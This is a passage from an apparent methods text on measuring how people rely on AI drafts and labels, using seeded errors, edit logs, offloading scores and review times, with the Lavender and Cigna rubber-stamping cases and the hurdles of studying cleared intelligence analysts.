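Blinding the panel avoids the problem. The panel sees the original images without the detector's boxes, labels and confidence figures or Nadia's answers. Each member records a judgment before the panel discusses the case. If the panel is judging whether a decision was reasonable, its members need to see the advice and its evidence without learning who turned out to be right. For Leila's forecast, they would get the monitors' reports and the tool's 10 percent estimate, but would not learn that the ceasefire had collapsed.

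The choice of cases can also reveal the tool's answer. To save time, a researcher might send the panel only the 34 images on which Nadia and the detector disagreed, which is enough to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. But panel members who know how the images were chosen will know that each one is disputed, so the researcher should mix in some on which Nadia and the detector agreed. These also help to estimate how often both were wrong. If the researcher assumed that every shared answer was right, the 8 shared errors would be counted as correct, raising Nadia's measured accuracy from 77 to 85 percent and the detector's from 80 to 88.

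Blinding cannot remove mistakes that the panel and the tool share. If the tool was trained on labels from the panel's own office, both may mistake the same decoy for a launcher. Researchers need evidence from another source, such as a photograph taken on the ground, to find that error.

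## Testing reliance on machine-written drafts and summaries

When a tool writes a report instead of labelling an image, an analyst can accept nearly all of its work and still miss most of its mistakes. Suppose a two-page draft on whether a country will resume missile tests contains 40 factual claims, four of them wrong. An analyst who corrects one of the wrong claims and keeps the other 39 claims has an agreement rate of 98 percent, but she has missed three of the four mistakes.

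What the draft omits and how it orders its points are also part of its advice. The draft may leave out a report that the tests have been cancelled. It may open with the military reasons for a test and leave the country's budget crisis to the last paragraph, which could mislead a reader even if every sentence is true. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that text from a language model can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which complicates the older measures of reliance. Most of those measures also require the analyst's own first answer, which an analyst who starts from a machine's draft doesn't have.

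Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 182 students who consulted ChatGPT during quizzes. For each of 315 conversations, they recorded whether ChatGPT was right, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right. A researcher could record the same four things for each claim in a draft. Recording relevance is useful because a claim can be true but irrelevant. However, the method does not cover what the draft leaves out, and someone has to know which claims are right.

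To test the influence of framing, the researcher can instead write two drafts with the same facts, one opening with the military reasons for a missile test and the other with the budget crisis, and assign analysts to them at random. If the first group's finished reports give a higher probability of a missile test than the second group's, and the difference is too large to be chance, the framing influenced the reports.

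### Planting errors

A researcher can test reliance on claims and omissions by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many the analysts correct. The researcher first needs a list of the mistakes the tool really makes. In *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a protocol for a study of machine-written hospital discharge documents, the treating physician checks each document and sorts its errors into seven predefined categories, including factual errors, omissions, unsupported content and contradictions. An agency could ask experienced analysts to do the same with 50 of its tool's drafts.

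The researcher then picks the types that matter most in intelligence work. In this invented example, the draft concerns a shipment of missile engines.

| Error type | What the sources say | What the altered draft says |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | A port clerk reported the shipment | A naval officer reported the shipment |
| Dropped caveat | The clerk heard about it from a friend | Nothing about how the clerk knew |
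| Inflated probability | The engines may be for a new missile | The engines are almost certainly for a new missile |
| Invented source | There is only one report | A second report confirms the shipment |
| Missing contrary report | An inspector found only farm machinery | Nothing about the inspector |

The mix of seeded errors should resemble the tool's own. In medicine, omissions seem to be more common than inventions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences in which language models writing clinical notes had a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. If an agency's tool had the same ratio, about 14 of 20 seeded errors should be omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on machine-written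 summaries of patients' records also reported missing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described a patient's heart-valve disease as "severe" when it was "moderate", an error much like overstating a probability.

Omissions need special care because the draft contains nothing for the analyst to question. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty. If the inspector's report is not in the folder that comes with the draft, an analyst has no fair chance of noticing that the draft left it out. The researcher should therefore include every omitted report among the sources the analyst can open.

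Planted errors also have to read like the tool's own. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, then had people rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34 percent did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8 percent sounded obviously machine-written. An analyst could spot a poorly fitting error without checking any facts. The researcher can test for this by showing a colleague a mix of planted errors and the tool's own and asking which are which. If the colleague does better than chance, the planted errors need rewriting.

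Where researchers plant errors also affects the results. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 hospital visits and found signs that different types of error tend to occur in different places. If researchers plant every error in the opening paragraph, they will mostly measure how carefully people read opening paragraphs. Spreading 20 errors over ten drafts is also better than putting them all in one, because an analyst who finds several mistakes on the first page will probably read the second more suspiciously than usual.

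Some drafts should contain no known errors, so that the researcher can count false alarms. An analyst who challenges every sentence will find all the seeded errors, but she will also waste time and may replace correct claims with wrong ones. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody can tell how many correct statements the best system flagged along with the 71 errors. Even a "clean" draft may contain errors that the researcher did not seed, so people who take no other part in the study should check it against the sources beforehand.

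The researcher then has to decide what counts as finding an error. If the false second report is missing from the finished text, the analyst may have noticed that it was invented or may have cut the sentence to save space. Asking analysts to give a short reason for each correction distinguishes the two, although it probably makes them more careful than they would be at work.

Finally, no planted error may reach a real product. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal*, a tutorial on testing machine-written replies to patients, recommends using an isolated test environment instead of the live system. An agency could keep its altered drafts on a separate system, label every file as test material and delete all copies afterwards. At the debriefing, the researcher goes through every planted error with the analysts, including the ones they missed. Otherwise an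 analyst may later remember a planted claim as fact, such as that a second report confirmed the shipment.

### Estimating how many natural errors remain

Seeded errors can also show roughly how many of the tool's own mistakes a reviewer has missed. Suppose Ingrid reviews ten drafts with 20 seeded errors. She finds 12 of these, along with 9 natural errors. If both kinds are equally easy to find, she probably found about 60 percent of each:

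$$\text{estimated natural errors}=\frac{\text{natural errors found}}{\text{share of seeded errors found}}=\frac{9}{12/20}=15$$

The drafts therefore contained about 15 natural errors, of which about 6 remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. If they release 20 tagged fish into a pond and later catch 12 of them along with 9 untagged ones, they estimate that the pond held about 15 untagged fish.

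The estimate is rough even when the assumption holds. Ingrid found 12 out of 20, so her true detection rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent, which would put the number of natural errors between 12 and 23. The range is wider still because the number of natural errors she found also depends partly on chance.

A bigger problem is that seeded and natural errors may not be equally easy to find. If the seeded errors are clumsy, like many of those in *Beyond Imitation*, Ingrid might find 60 percent of them but only 30 percent of the natural ones. In that case, the drafts contained 30 natural errors, and she found 9 and missed 21, not 6. If the seeded errors are too subtle, she might find 60 percent of them but 90 percent of the natural ones. The drafts would then have contained only 10 natural errors, and she would have missed one.

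The estimate also fails if the seeded errors are a different mix of types from the natural ones. Suppose 12 of the 20 seeded errors were false statements and 8 were omissions.

| | False statements | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Seeded errors found | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Natural errors found | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Estimated natural errors | 6 | 16 | 22 |

Calculating each error type separately gives 22 natural errors instead of 15. Of the 13 that remain, about 12 are omissions. The combined calculation was too low because Ingrid finds most false statements but few omissions, and the tool makes more omissions than the researcher seeded. The figure of 16 depends on only two seeded omissions that she found, so a real study would need many more.

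The 9 natural errors Ingrid corrected must also be real errors. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* reports that in one study comparing AI with people extracting hospital quality measures from records, the AI was right in nearly half of the disagreements. If 3 of Ingrid's 9 corrections were mistaken, the simple estimate would fall from 15 to 10. Someone else should check each correction against the sources before the researcher counts it.

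### What an edit log shows

Seeding errors takes a lot of preparation, while software can log edits automatically. The simplest measure is the share of the tool's words that survive in the final text. Another is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. Both are easy to compute and can badly misrepresent what an analyst did. Take this sentence from a draft:

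> The ministry will almost certainly approve the sale in March.

When an analyst changes "almost certainly" to "probably", the edit distance counted in words is 2 (one substitution and one deletion). Moving "in March" to the front of the sentence gives an edit distance of 4, twice as large, even though it leaves the meaning unchanged.

Doctors' use of machine-written notes suggests that many edits do not correct errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation, yet 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the documentation. These are the doctors' own estimates, but if they are roughly right, some doctors must be editing many notes for style or completeness.

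Logs can also leave out the drafts that people liked least. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of machine-drafted replies to patients. In trials with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and they edited nearly all of the ones they used. Edit distance calculated only from the used drafts would make the tool look better than it was. A log should therefore include drafts that people opened and abandoned.

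The share of claims whose sources the analyst opened is a better sign of checking. The order in which she reads the sources and the draft also matters. If she reads the sources first, she can form her own view and may notice that a report is missing from the draft. An analyst who starts with the draft may look only at the sources it cites. The time she spends on the draft is another clue, but a long review can still be careless.

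### Telling a good draft from a poor review

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits may mean that the draft was good or that nobody checked it. Asking the reviewers to rate the drafts doesn't establish which is true. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 notes over two months. The researchers had figures from the software company on how much of the text the physicians edited, and the physicians also assessed 356 notes for four kinds of error. But a physician who overlooks an error while editing may well overlook it again when assessing the note.

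Researchers can seed drafts with known errors to distinguish an analyst who keeps most of the text after checking it carefully from one who accepts it with little checking. Suppose Sofia and Marek review the same ten drafts, which total 5,000 words, and each keeps 97 percent of the text. Sofia corrects 18 of the 20 seeded errors and Marek corrects 3.

Sofia would probably have found most other errors of the kinds the researcher planted, so her few edits are good evidence that the drafts contained few of them. We can infer almost nothing about the drafts from Marek's few edits. He changed as many words as Sofia, but mostly for style. Because correcting an error often takes only a word or two, the share of text kept could not distinguish the two reviewers.

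Researchers can then use the log to see why Marek missed 17 errors. Suppose he never opened the relevant source for 14 of them, and for the other 3 he opened it but still kept the false claim. Making the sources easier to open or giving him more time might help with the 14. The other 3 may call for training in comparing a claim with its source. If the log showed the opposite pattern, easier access to the sources would do little good.

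A test session can make people more careful than usual. Researchers can check for this by comparing logs from the test with logs from ordinary work. If an analyst opens sources for 30 percent of claims in the test but only 5 percent on a normal day, the analyst probably misses more errors in real reports than in the test.

### An experiment that combined the two

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people at two universities to do three kinds of task with help from GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to give false information. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, copy, paste and deletion.

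In one task, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word scientific article. The model's summary contained 11 errors, such as saying that sneezing flushes out "cells" when the article said "particulates". In a second task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the model's advice contained 20 errors that they could check online, including wrong admission prices. The researchers scored over-reliance in both tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. The third task was to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the model's wrong ranking and once without help.

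People who kept more errors in the trip task often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, and did not edit the result. Those who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the pasted text. In the summary and trip tasks, people who kept few errors also tended to read the task page before they turned to the model. In the ranking task, some of the people who relied most on the model went back to it for every item.

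These patterns are better treated as ideas for what to log than as established warning signs. The researchers divided the logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and sorted them by computer into 154 groups. They kept 54 groups whose over-reliance scores were similar in data held back for checking, and only 18 of those had clearly high or low scores. Some groups were small; the habit of returning to the model for every ranking came from a group of seven people.

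The design may also have exaggerated reliance. The researchers told participants to use the model and take the task seriously, or their pay might be reduced. They also instructed the model to maintain its errors in the summary task even when challenged, whereas a real tool might have retracted them. But the scoring could make participants look more careful than they were, because leaving the sneezing sentence out of a summary earned the same credit as correcting it.

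### Citations and physicians' reliance

An invented source may do more harm than an ordinary false claim because it also makes the claim look well supported. The best figures on this come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). In that study, 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians also rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer.

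| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 34% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | 92% | 35% |

When the model's answer had a supporting citation, the physicians were much more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also worse at telling right advice from wrong, with a d′ of 0.35 instead of about 1.0.

The citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to judge that its source supported it. Researchers could settle this with a seeded-error test, in which they plant the same false claim in two versions of a draft, one with a citation and one without, and randomly assign analysts to a version. The cited source should be a real report that does not support the claim, so that an analyst who opens it can discover the mistake.

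Experiments that score only the final answer reveal much less about reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than those who did not, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The scores do not show which of GPT-4's suggestions the physicians accepted.

### The offloading score

A researcher can also ask how much of the work an analyst gave to the tool, whether or not the result was right. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate this by working out how many steps the person would have needed without the tool:

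$$\text{offloading score}=\frac{m-n}{m}$$

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the estimated number without the tool. Suppose an analyst writes a report in 12 steps and uses AI for 3 of them, such as asking for a summary of a folder of reports. Without AI, those 3 steps would have taken 11, such as opening each report and taking notes. The report would then have taken 9 + 11 = 20 steps, so n is 12, m is 20, and her offloading score is (20 − 12)/20, or 0.40.

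Padmakumar and colleagues automated the calculation. Software recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots, and a language model grouped these into steps. Another model identified the steps that involved AI and described what an average person would have done without it. Human raters rated over 85 percent of a sample of these imagined steps as at least moderately plausible.

To test the score, the researchers hired 40 experienced freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

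| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | .018 |
| Share of code from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | .072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | .881 |

Only the offloading score differed significantly between the groups, but the share of code from AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group. With 20 people in each group, the study may simply have been too small for that difference to reach significance (p = .072), so these results do not show that the offloading score is a much better measure than the share of code from AI.

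The score also depends heavily on the language model's estimates. Programmers given one hour used AI for 17 steps on average, and those given four hours used it for 18. The average figures imply that the model counted each AI step as replacing roughly eight human steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. Much of the difference in scores therefore comes from the model's estimate of work that nobody did. The estimate has some basis in behaviour, since the one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 26 percent of the interactions the researchers classified, compared with 12 percent in the four-hour group.

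A high score does not by itself mean over-reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues asked the programmers ten questions about how their own code worked. Those with higher offloading scores understood it slightly less well, but the correlation was only −.145, which could easily be chance with 40 people. The correlation strengthened to −.440 when the researchers left out the roughly 30 percent of programmers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. However, removing people who don't fit a pattern nearly always makes it look stronger. Some of the excluded programmers said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and the researchers suggest that they were learning from it.

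The score would need adapting for intelligence analysis. An analyst who spends ten minutes deciding whether to believe a source may produce no visible steps. The score also treats all steps alike, so handing over ten steps of formatting counts as much as ten steps of reading the original reports. Researchers could calculate it separately for finding sources, reading, judging and writing, then compare each figure with the number of seeded errors the analyst missed. If analysts who offload their reading miss more omissions, an agency would know which part of the work analysts should keep doing themselves.

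### Tests with intelligence analysts

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, mostly on using AI to investigate cyber threats or analyse publicly available information, and reports that evaluation by human analysts "remains largely absent". The studies focus on collecting and analysing information, with little on verification and reporting, the stages at which an analyst would correct a draft.

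The review may have missed such a test, because Palmieri and colleagues chose the studies partly by expert judgment and agencies may have run tests that they have not published. The review also found little information about the errors themselves. More than twenty of the studies name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a system built for this kind of intelligence work hallucinates. It reported a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. An agency that wants to plant realistic errors will therefore have to count its own tool's mistakes first.

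## Reading review time as a sign of rubber-stamping

An agency that has not counted its tool's mistakes can look at how long analysts spend on each output before they approve it. Very short times may mean that they are rubber-stamping, which is approving the tool's work without examining it. The measure is easy to collect because it needs only the times of two clicks. It is also easy to misread, because the clicks may not show whether or when an analyst read the output.

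### How logs produce a review time

Review time is usually the interval between opening an item and deciding on it. If Yusuf opens a machine-written summary at 9:14:05 and approves it at 9:15:35, his review time is 90 seconds. Some software saves only the time of each approval, so the researcher has to use the gap between approvals, which includes anything else Yusuf did in between.

Time away from the screen makes reviews look longer than they were. If Yusuf opens a summary at noon, goes to lunch and approves it at 12:45, the log shows a 45-minute review. Researchers can stop the clock after, say, 60 seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, but an analyst may touch neither while reading a full screen of text. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, suggests treating prolonged inactivity as a possible sign of hesitation. If so, stopping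 the clock would discard some of the time an analyst spent thinking.

Batch approval can make summaries that an analyst has read look rubber-stamped. Suppose Yusuf spends half an hour reading 20 summaries, ticks them all and approves them with one click. Depending on the software, the log may record the half hour against a single summary or give each one a fraction of a second. Researchers should record a batch as one event, note how many items it contained and analyse it separately from single approvals.

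Yusuf may also have read the underlying reports in another program, on paper, or before the tool produced its summary. The tool's log records none of this. Logs from the source database can record some of this reading, and a researcher who watches a few analysts work for an hour will learn where they do their checking.

### A floor for reading time

For a text, a researcher can calculate the shortest time in which the analyst could have read it:

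$$\text{reading-time floor}=\frac{\text{words in the text}}{\text{words read per minute}}=\frac{300}{240}=1.25\text{ minutes}=75\text{ seconds}$$

If Yusuf reads 240 words a minute and approves a 300-word summary after 10 seconds, he had time to read about 40 words. Reading the whole summary in that time would have required 1,800 words a minute, so he cannot have read it all in those 10 seconds. People read at different speeds, so it is best to measure each analyst's speed on similar material. The exact speed matters little here, because even at 480 words a minute he would have needed 37.5 seconds.

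Checking a summary takes longer than reading it. If the summary draws on 900 words of source reports, reading those as well raises the minimum review time to five minutes. Image labels have no word count, but a researcher can estimate the minimum by timing experienced analysts while they do the least that the instructions require, such as opening the image at full resolution and looking at the labelled object. A review time above the minimum does not show that the analyst read the material, because the screen may have been idle.

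Comparing the mean review time with the floor can hide nearly all the fast approvals. If Yusuf handles 240 summaries in an eight-hour shift, he averages two minutes each, well above the 75-second floor. But he may have spent an hour on each of 7 summaries and the remaining hour on the other 233, at about 15 seconds each. His median would then be about 15 seconds, and 97 percent of his approvals would be below the floor.

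The median review time can also mislead. If an analyst approved 100 summaries in 5 seconds each and spent over three minutes on each of the other 140, the median would be over three minutes and look excellent. Researchers should therefore report the share of approvals that took less than the minimum time needed to read a summary, and plot all the review times.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

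Review time was cited as evidence in the public dispute over Lavender, a system used by Israeli military intelligence. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. One intelligence officer he interviewed spoke of investing "20 seconds for each target at this stage" and handling dozens a day, according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. According to Longreads (2024), this check was meant to confirm that the target was male.

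The 20-second figure is therefore one unnamed officer's estimate of their own usual review time, and no log supports it. "At this stage" could mean a step in the process or a period of the war. A later article in +972 Magazine attributed the figure to "intelligence officers", which makes one person's recollection look like a finding about a group.

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the IDF later added that an authorised officer also had to approve the targets. These statements cover the rules but not how long the examinations took or how often officers skipped them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published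 by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that vetting a target from Lavender or from Gospel, a system that recommends sites such as tunnels and rocket launchers, could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* and conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect".

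That conclusion is too strong. The same investigation quotes a soldier who said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said the only corroboration required at certain times was that the target was male, which fits the 20-second account. Both figures come from personal accounts and may concern different units, weeks or steps in the work. Logs broken down by unit and week could show how common each kind of review was.

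Review time is less informative than what the officer checked. Twenty seconds may be enough to establish that a target is male, but even a longer check of the target's sex would still miss every man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant. Officers told +972 and Local Call that an internal assessment had found roughly one in ten identifications to be wrong.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

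The figure for Cigna, an American health insurer, comes from company documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PXDX system flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These documents are much stronger evidence of speed than one officer's recollection.

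However, ProPublica does not explain how Cigna timed a claim within a batch. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, which is a sixth of the average in the documents.

We could infer little about Yusuf from a mean of two minutes, but a mean of 1.2 seconds is informative because no review can take less than zero time. At that average, 300,000 denials took 100 hours. Spending 30 seconds each on just 12,000 claims would have used all 100 hours, leaving no time for the rest. So the doctors must have spent less than 30 seconds on at least 96 percent of the claims.

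Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that PBS read on air, it added that automation gave its medical directors time for more complex reviews. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the number of denials.

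The interviews are more direct evidence of rubber-stamping than the 1.2-second review time. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. If they are right, the speed was not due to an earlier human review. The claims may still have been easy to decide, since Muney believed the system simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

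Review time cannot show whether the denials were correct. In one case, an independent reviewer overturned the denial of a $350 vitamin D test after a second Cigna doctor had upheld it. But Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, and the appealed claims could be very different from the rest, so even a complete record of appeals would be a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate.

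Cigna's doctors also knew the company was measuring them. It sent them a monthly spreadsheet that let more than 70 of them compare their output, according to a follow-up article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' organisation. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Debbie Day, a former medical director, said speed helped determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors. An agency that rewards fast reviews will encourage analysts to approve without reading. If it instead requires at least 75 seconds per summary, some will leave the summary open while they do something else.

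### Expertise, easy items and earlier review

An analyst may be fast because she is an expert, because the items are easy, or because she or a colleague has already checked them. Researchers can test these explanations by comparing her times on different items and counting the seeded errors she catches. Suppose Clara, Viktor and Noor all review the same 200 detector labels, each with a median review time of 12 seconds.

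| | Clara | Viktor | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time on easy images | 9 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Median time on hard images | 31 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Median time on right labels | 11 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Median time on wrong labels | 26 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Seeded errors caught | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Clara is fast because most of the images are easy for her. She slows down when an image is hard or a label is wrong, and she catches most of the errors. Viktor spends the same time on everything and misses 16 of the 20 seeded errors, so he is probably rubber-stamping. Noor had studied the images in another program before opening the tool, but her times look just like Viktor's, so only her results on the seeded errors distinguish her from him.

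The researcher needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the review times being tested, such as how often other analysts misjudge each image without the detector. Wrong labels tend to be on hard images, so the researcher should compare right and wrong labels on images of similar difficulty. If Clara still takes longer over the wrong ones, she has probably noticed that something is wrong. Rejecting a label may also require typing a correction, so timing should stop before she begins to type.

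To find out whether fast reviews miss more errors, the researcher compares the share caught among seeded errors reviewed quickly with the share caught among those reviewed slowly. Looking only at approvals would not work, because every approval of a seeded error is a miss, however long the review took.

Researchers should also compare each analyst's fast decisions with the same analyst's slow ones. If they pooled Clara's decisions with Viktor's, speed would appear to cause misses partly because Viktor is both careless and quick on wrong labels. Even among her own decisions, Clara may catch an error because she took longer, or she may take longer because she has spotted an error and wants to be sure.

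### Review time and accuracy in an experiment

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured both time and accuracy in a small experiment. Twelve cybersecurity analysts and 12 graduate students each judged whether 16 simulated security alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with advice from an AI. Each participant judged four alerts on each of four displays, which explained the advice in different ways.

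| Explanation shown with the advice | Accuracy | Average time per alert | Changed first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| What would have changed the advice | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence level, with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

Inspection time was a poor guide to accuracy. The display with the highest accuracy took only 0.7 seconds longer than the one with the lowest, and the fastest display was not the least accurate. Participants spent the longest on the explanations of what would have changed the advice, averaging 7.2 seconds per alert. When shown only the confidence level, 42 percent said they glanced at the display but rarely inspected the details. Rajhans also reports that people read the written reasoning quickly and that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

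These results do not show whether slower reviewers catch more errors. The displays differed in the information they gave as well as in how long people took to review them, and each accuracy figure comes from only 96 decisions. Rajhans also reports accuracy for all alerts combined, not separately for those on which the AI was wrong. To relate review time to error detection, a researcher would need to publish, for each decision, the review time, whether the advice was wrong and whether the participant rejected it.

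To test whether extra time helps, a researcher can keep the display the same and disable the approve button for 30 seconds on a random half of the items, with seeded errors in both halves. If an analyst catches many more errors when made to wait, a slower pace may improve their work. If the analyst catches just as few, they may only be waiting for the button, and the agency will have to find out why they aren't looking at the images.

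## Recruiting cleared analysts and publishing the results

To test even a simple interface change on working analysts, such as disabling an approve button, a researcher needs an intelligence agency's permission, and often needs permission again to publish the results. Few studies of analysts and AI get both permissions.

### From the first request to publication

A university psychologist who wants to measure how often analysts accept a detector's wrong labels must first persuade a manager to release them from their work. A 90-minute session with 32 analysts takes 48 hours of their time, and the manager may refuse because the office is busy or because the results could embarrass it. Government scientists at Dstl also find getting permission slow, and they warn that the few people available may provide too little data for a statistically significant result.

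If the analysts work with classified images, researchers need a security clearance to watch the analysts work. An agency has to sponsor each researcher, investigators have to check the researcher's background, and foreign citizens may be ineligible. The analysts work in secure rooms, where researchers generally can't bring phones, laptops or voice recorders. If the computers there have no internet connection, researchers can't use ordinary online survey software and have to get their own program approved and installed.

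Software problems can limit a study even when its material is unclassified. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) planned to show each participant 100 photographs but reduced this to 80 after technical difficulties on a secure research server.

The detector's accuracy may also be classified, because it would tell an adversary how often the detector fails. Helen could reveal it without stating it. For example, any reader can work out from the counts of Nadia's eight patterns that her detector was right on 80 of 100 images. Helen could publish only Nadia's relative scores of 50 and 67 percent, but then readers couldn't judge how precise they are. A better solution is to simulate the detector. If Helen writes the labels herself, she can choose the error rate and publish it.

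The last obstacle is prepublication review. People who have held certain clearances must let the government check their writing for classified information before they publish it. If the reviewers remove a figure that Helen's conclusion depends on, she may have nothing left to publish.

The published studies document the shortage of participants, the delays in getting permission and the server problems. The other obstacles follow from the general rules for classified work, and there seems to be no public count of how many studies each has stopped.

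### Ethics review and operational activities

Helen will also need a decision from an ethics board. In the United States, the Common Rule, the main set of rules for federally supported research on people, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), the version that applies to the Department of Health and Human Services, lists four kinds of activity that do not count as research. One is "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions.

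This does not exempt everything an intelligence agency does. The same definitions list the CIA as an example of an agency that applies the rules to its research. HHS said in 2017 that the clause only clarified existing practice and was not intended to narrow the Common Rule. It also decided against a separate exclusion for quality-improvement work.

Suppose an agency shows 40 analysts a set of test images to decide whether to buy a detector. If the agency determines that the test is an authorised operational activity, the Common Rule does not require an ethics board to review it. If someone runs the same sessions to learn how people rely on detectors in general, they are doing research. The rule's clause on operational activities does not mention software tests, so it is an inference that agencies apply it to them.

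The Common Rule does not stop an agency from publishing an operational test, but publishing is harder if nobody planned for it, because the analysts may never have consented to research and journals usually ask for an ethics decision. One exemption can cover later research by a government agency on data it collected for other purposes. It is still much safer to get the ethics decision, and a written agreement about which figures the agency will release, before the first session.

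Ethics review can be light. Northwestern University exempted Kamali and colleagues' study from full review, though participants still gave informed consent. A study with seeded errors needs more care, because the Common Rule's exemption for harmless experiments with adults covers deception only if participants agree beforehand that they may be misled. Helen should ask for that agreement if she plans to hide the errors.

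### How selective release can mislead outsiders

The lack of published studies doesn't show that agencies have not tested their analysts, because outsiders cannot tell an unpublished evaluation from one that never took place. Dstl has acknowledged running its own experiments, and the public learned of an internal assessment of Lavender only because officers described it to reporters. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI is changing how analysts think and decide. Her note appeared in a public issue, labelled "Extracts", of the CIA's journal, which suggests that the public sees only part of the journal.

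Selective release can make analysts look better or worse than they are. Suppose an agency has run ten studies of how often its analysts accept wrong advice. Five found a rate of 20 percent and five found 60 percent, so the average is 40 percent. If the agency publishes four of the low results and one high one, to reassure the officials who fund it, outsiders will calculate an average of 28 percent. If reporters instead obtain four high results and one low one, because people are more likely to talk when something has gone wrong, the average will be 52 percent.

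Secrecy about tools can also make published results misleading. If an agency allows publication only of tests with old or simple tools, outsiders may conclude that AI helps analysts little, even if the classified tools help them more. Or they may overestimate how much AI helps, since analysts may find a simple tool's errors easier to spot.

Public preregistration helps with part of this problem. Kamali and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting any data, so readers can compare the plan with what the researchers did. But preregistration doesn't reveal unregistered studies. An agency could at least publish the number of evaluations it has run, so outsiders would know how many results are missing.

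### Routes to analysts

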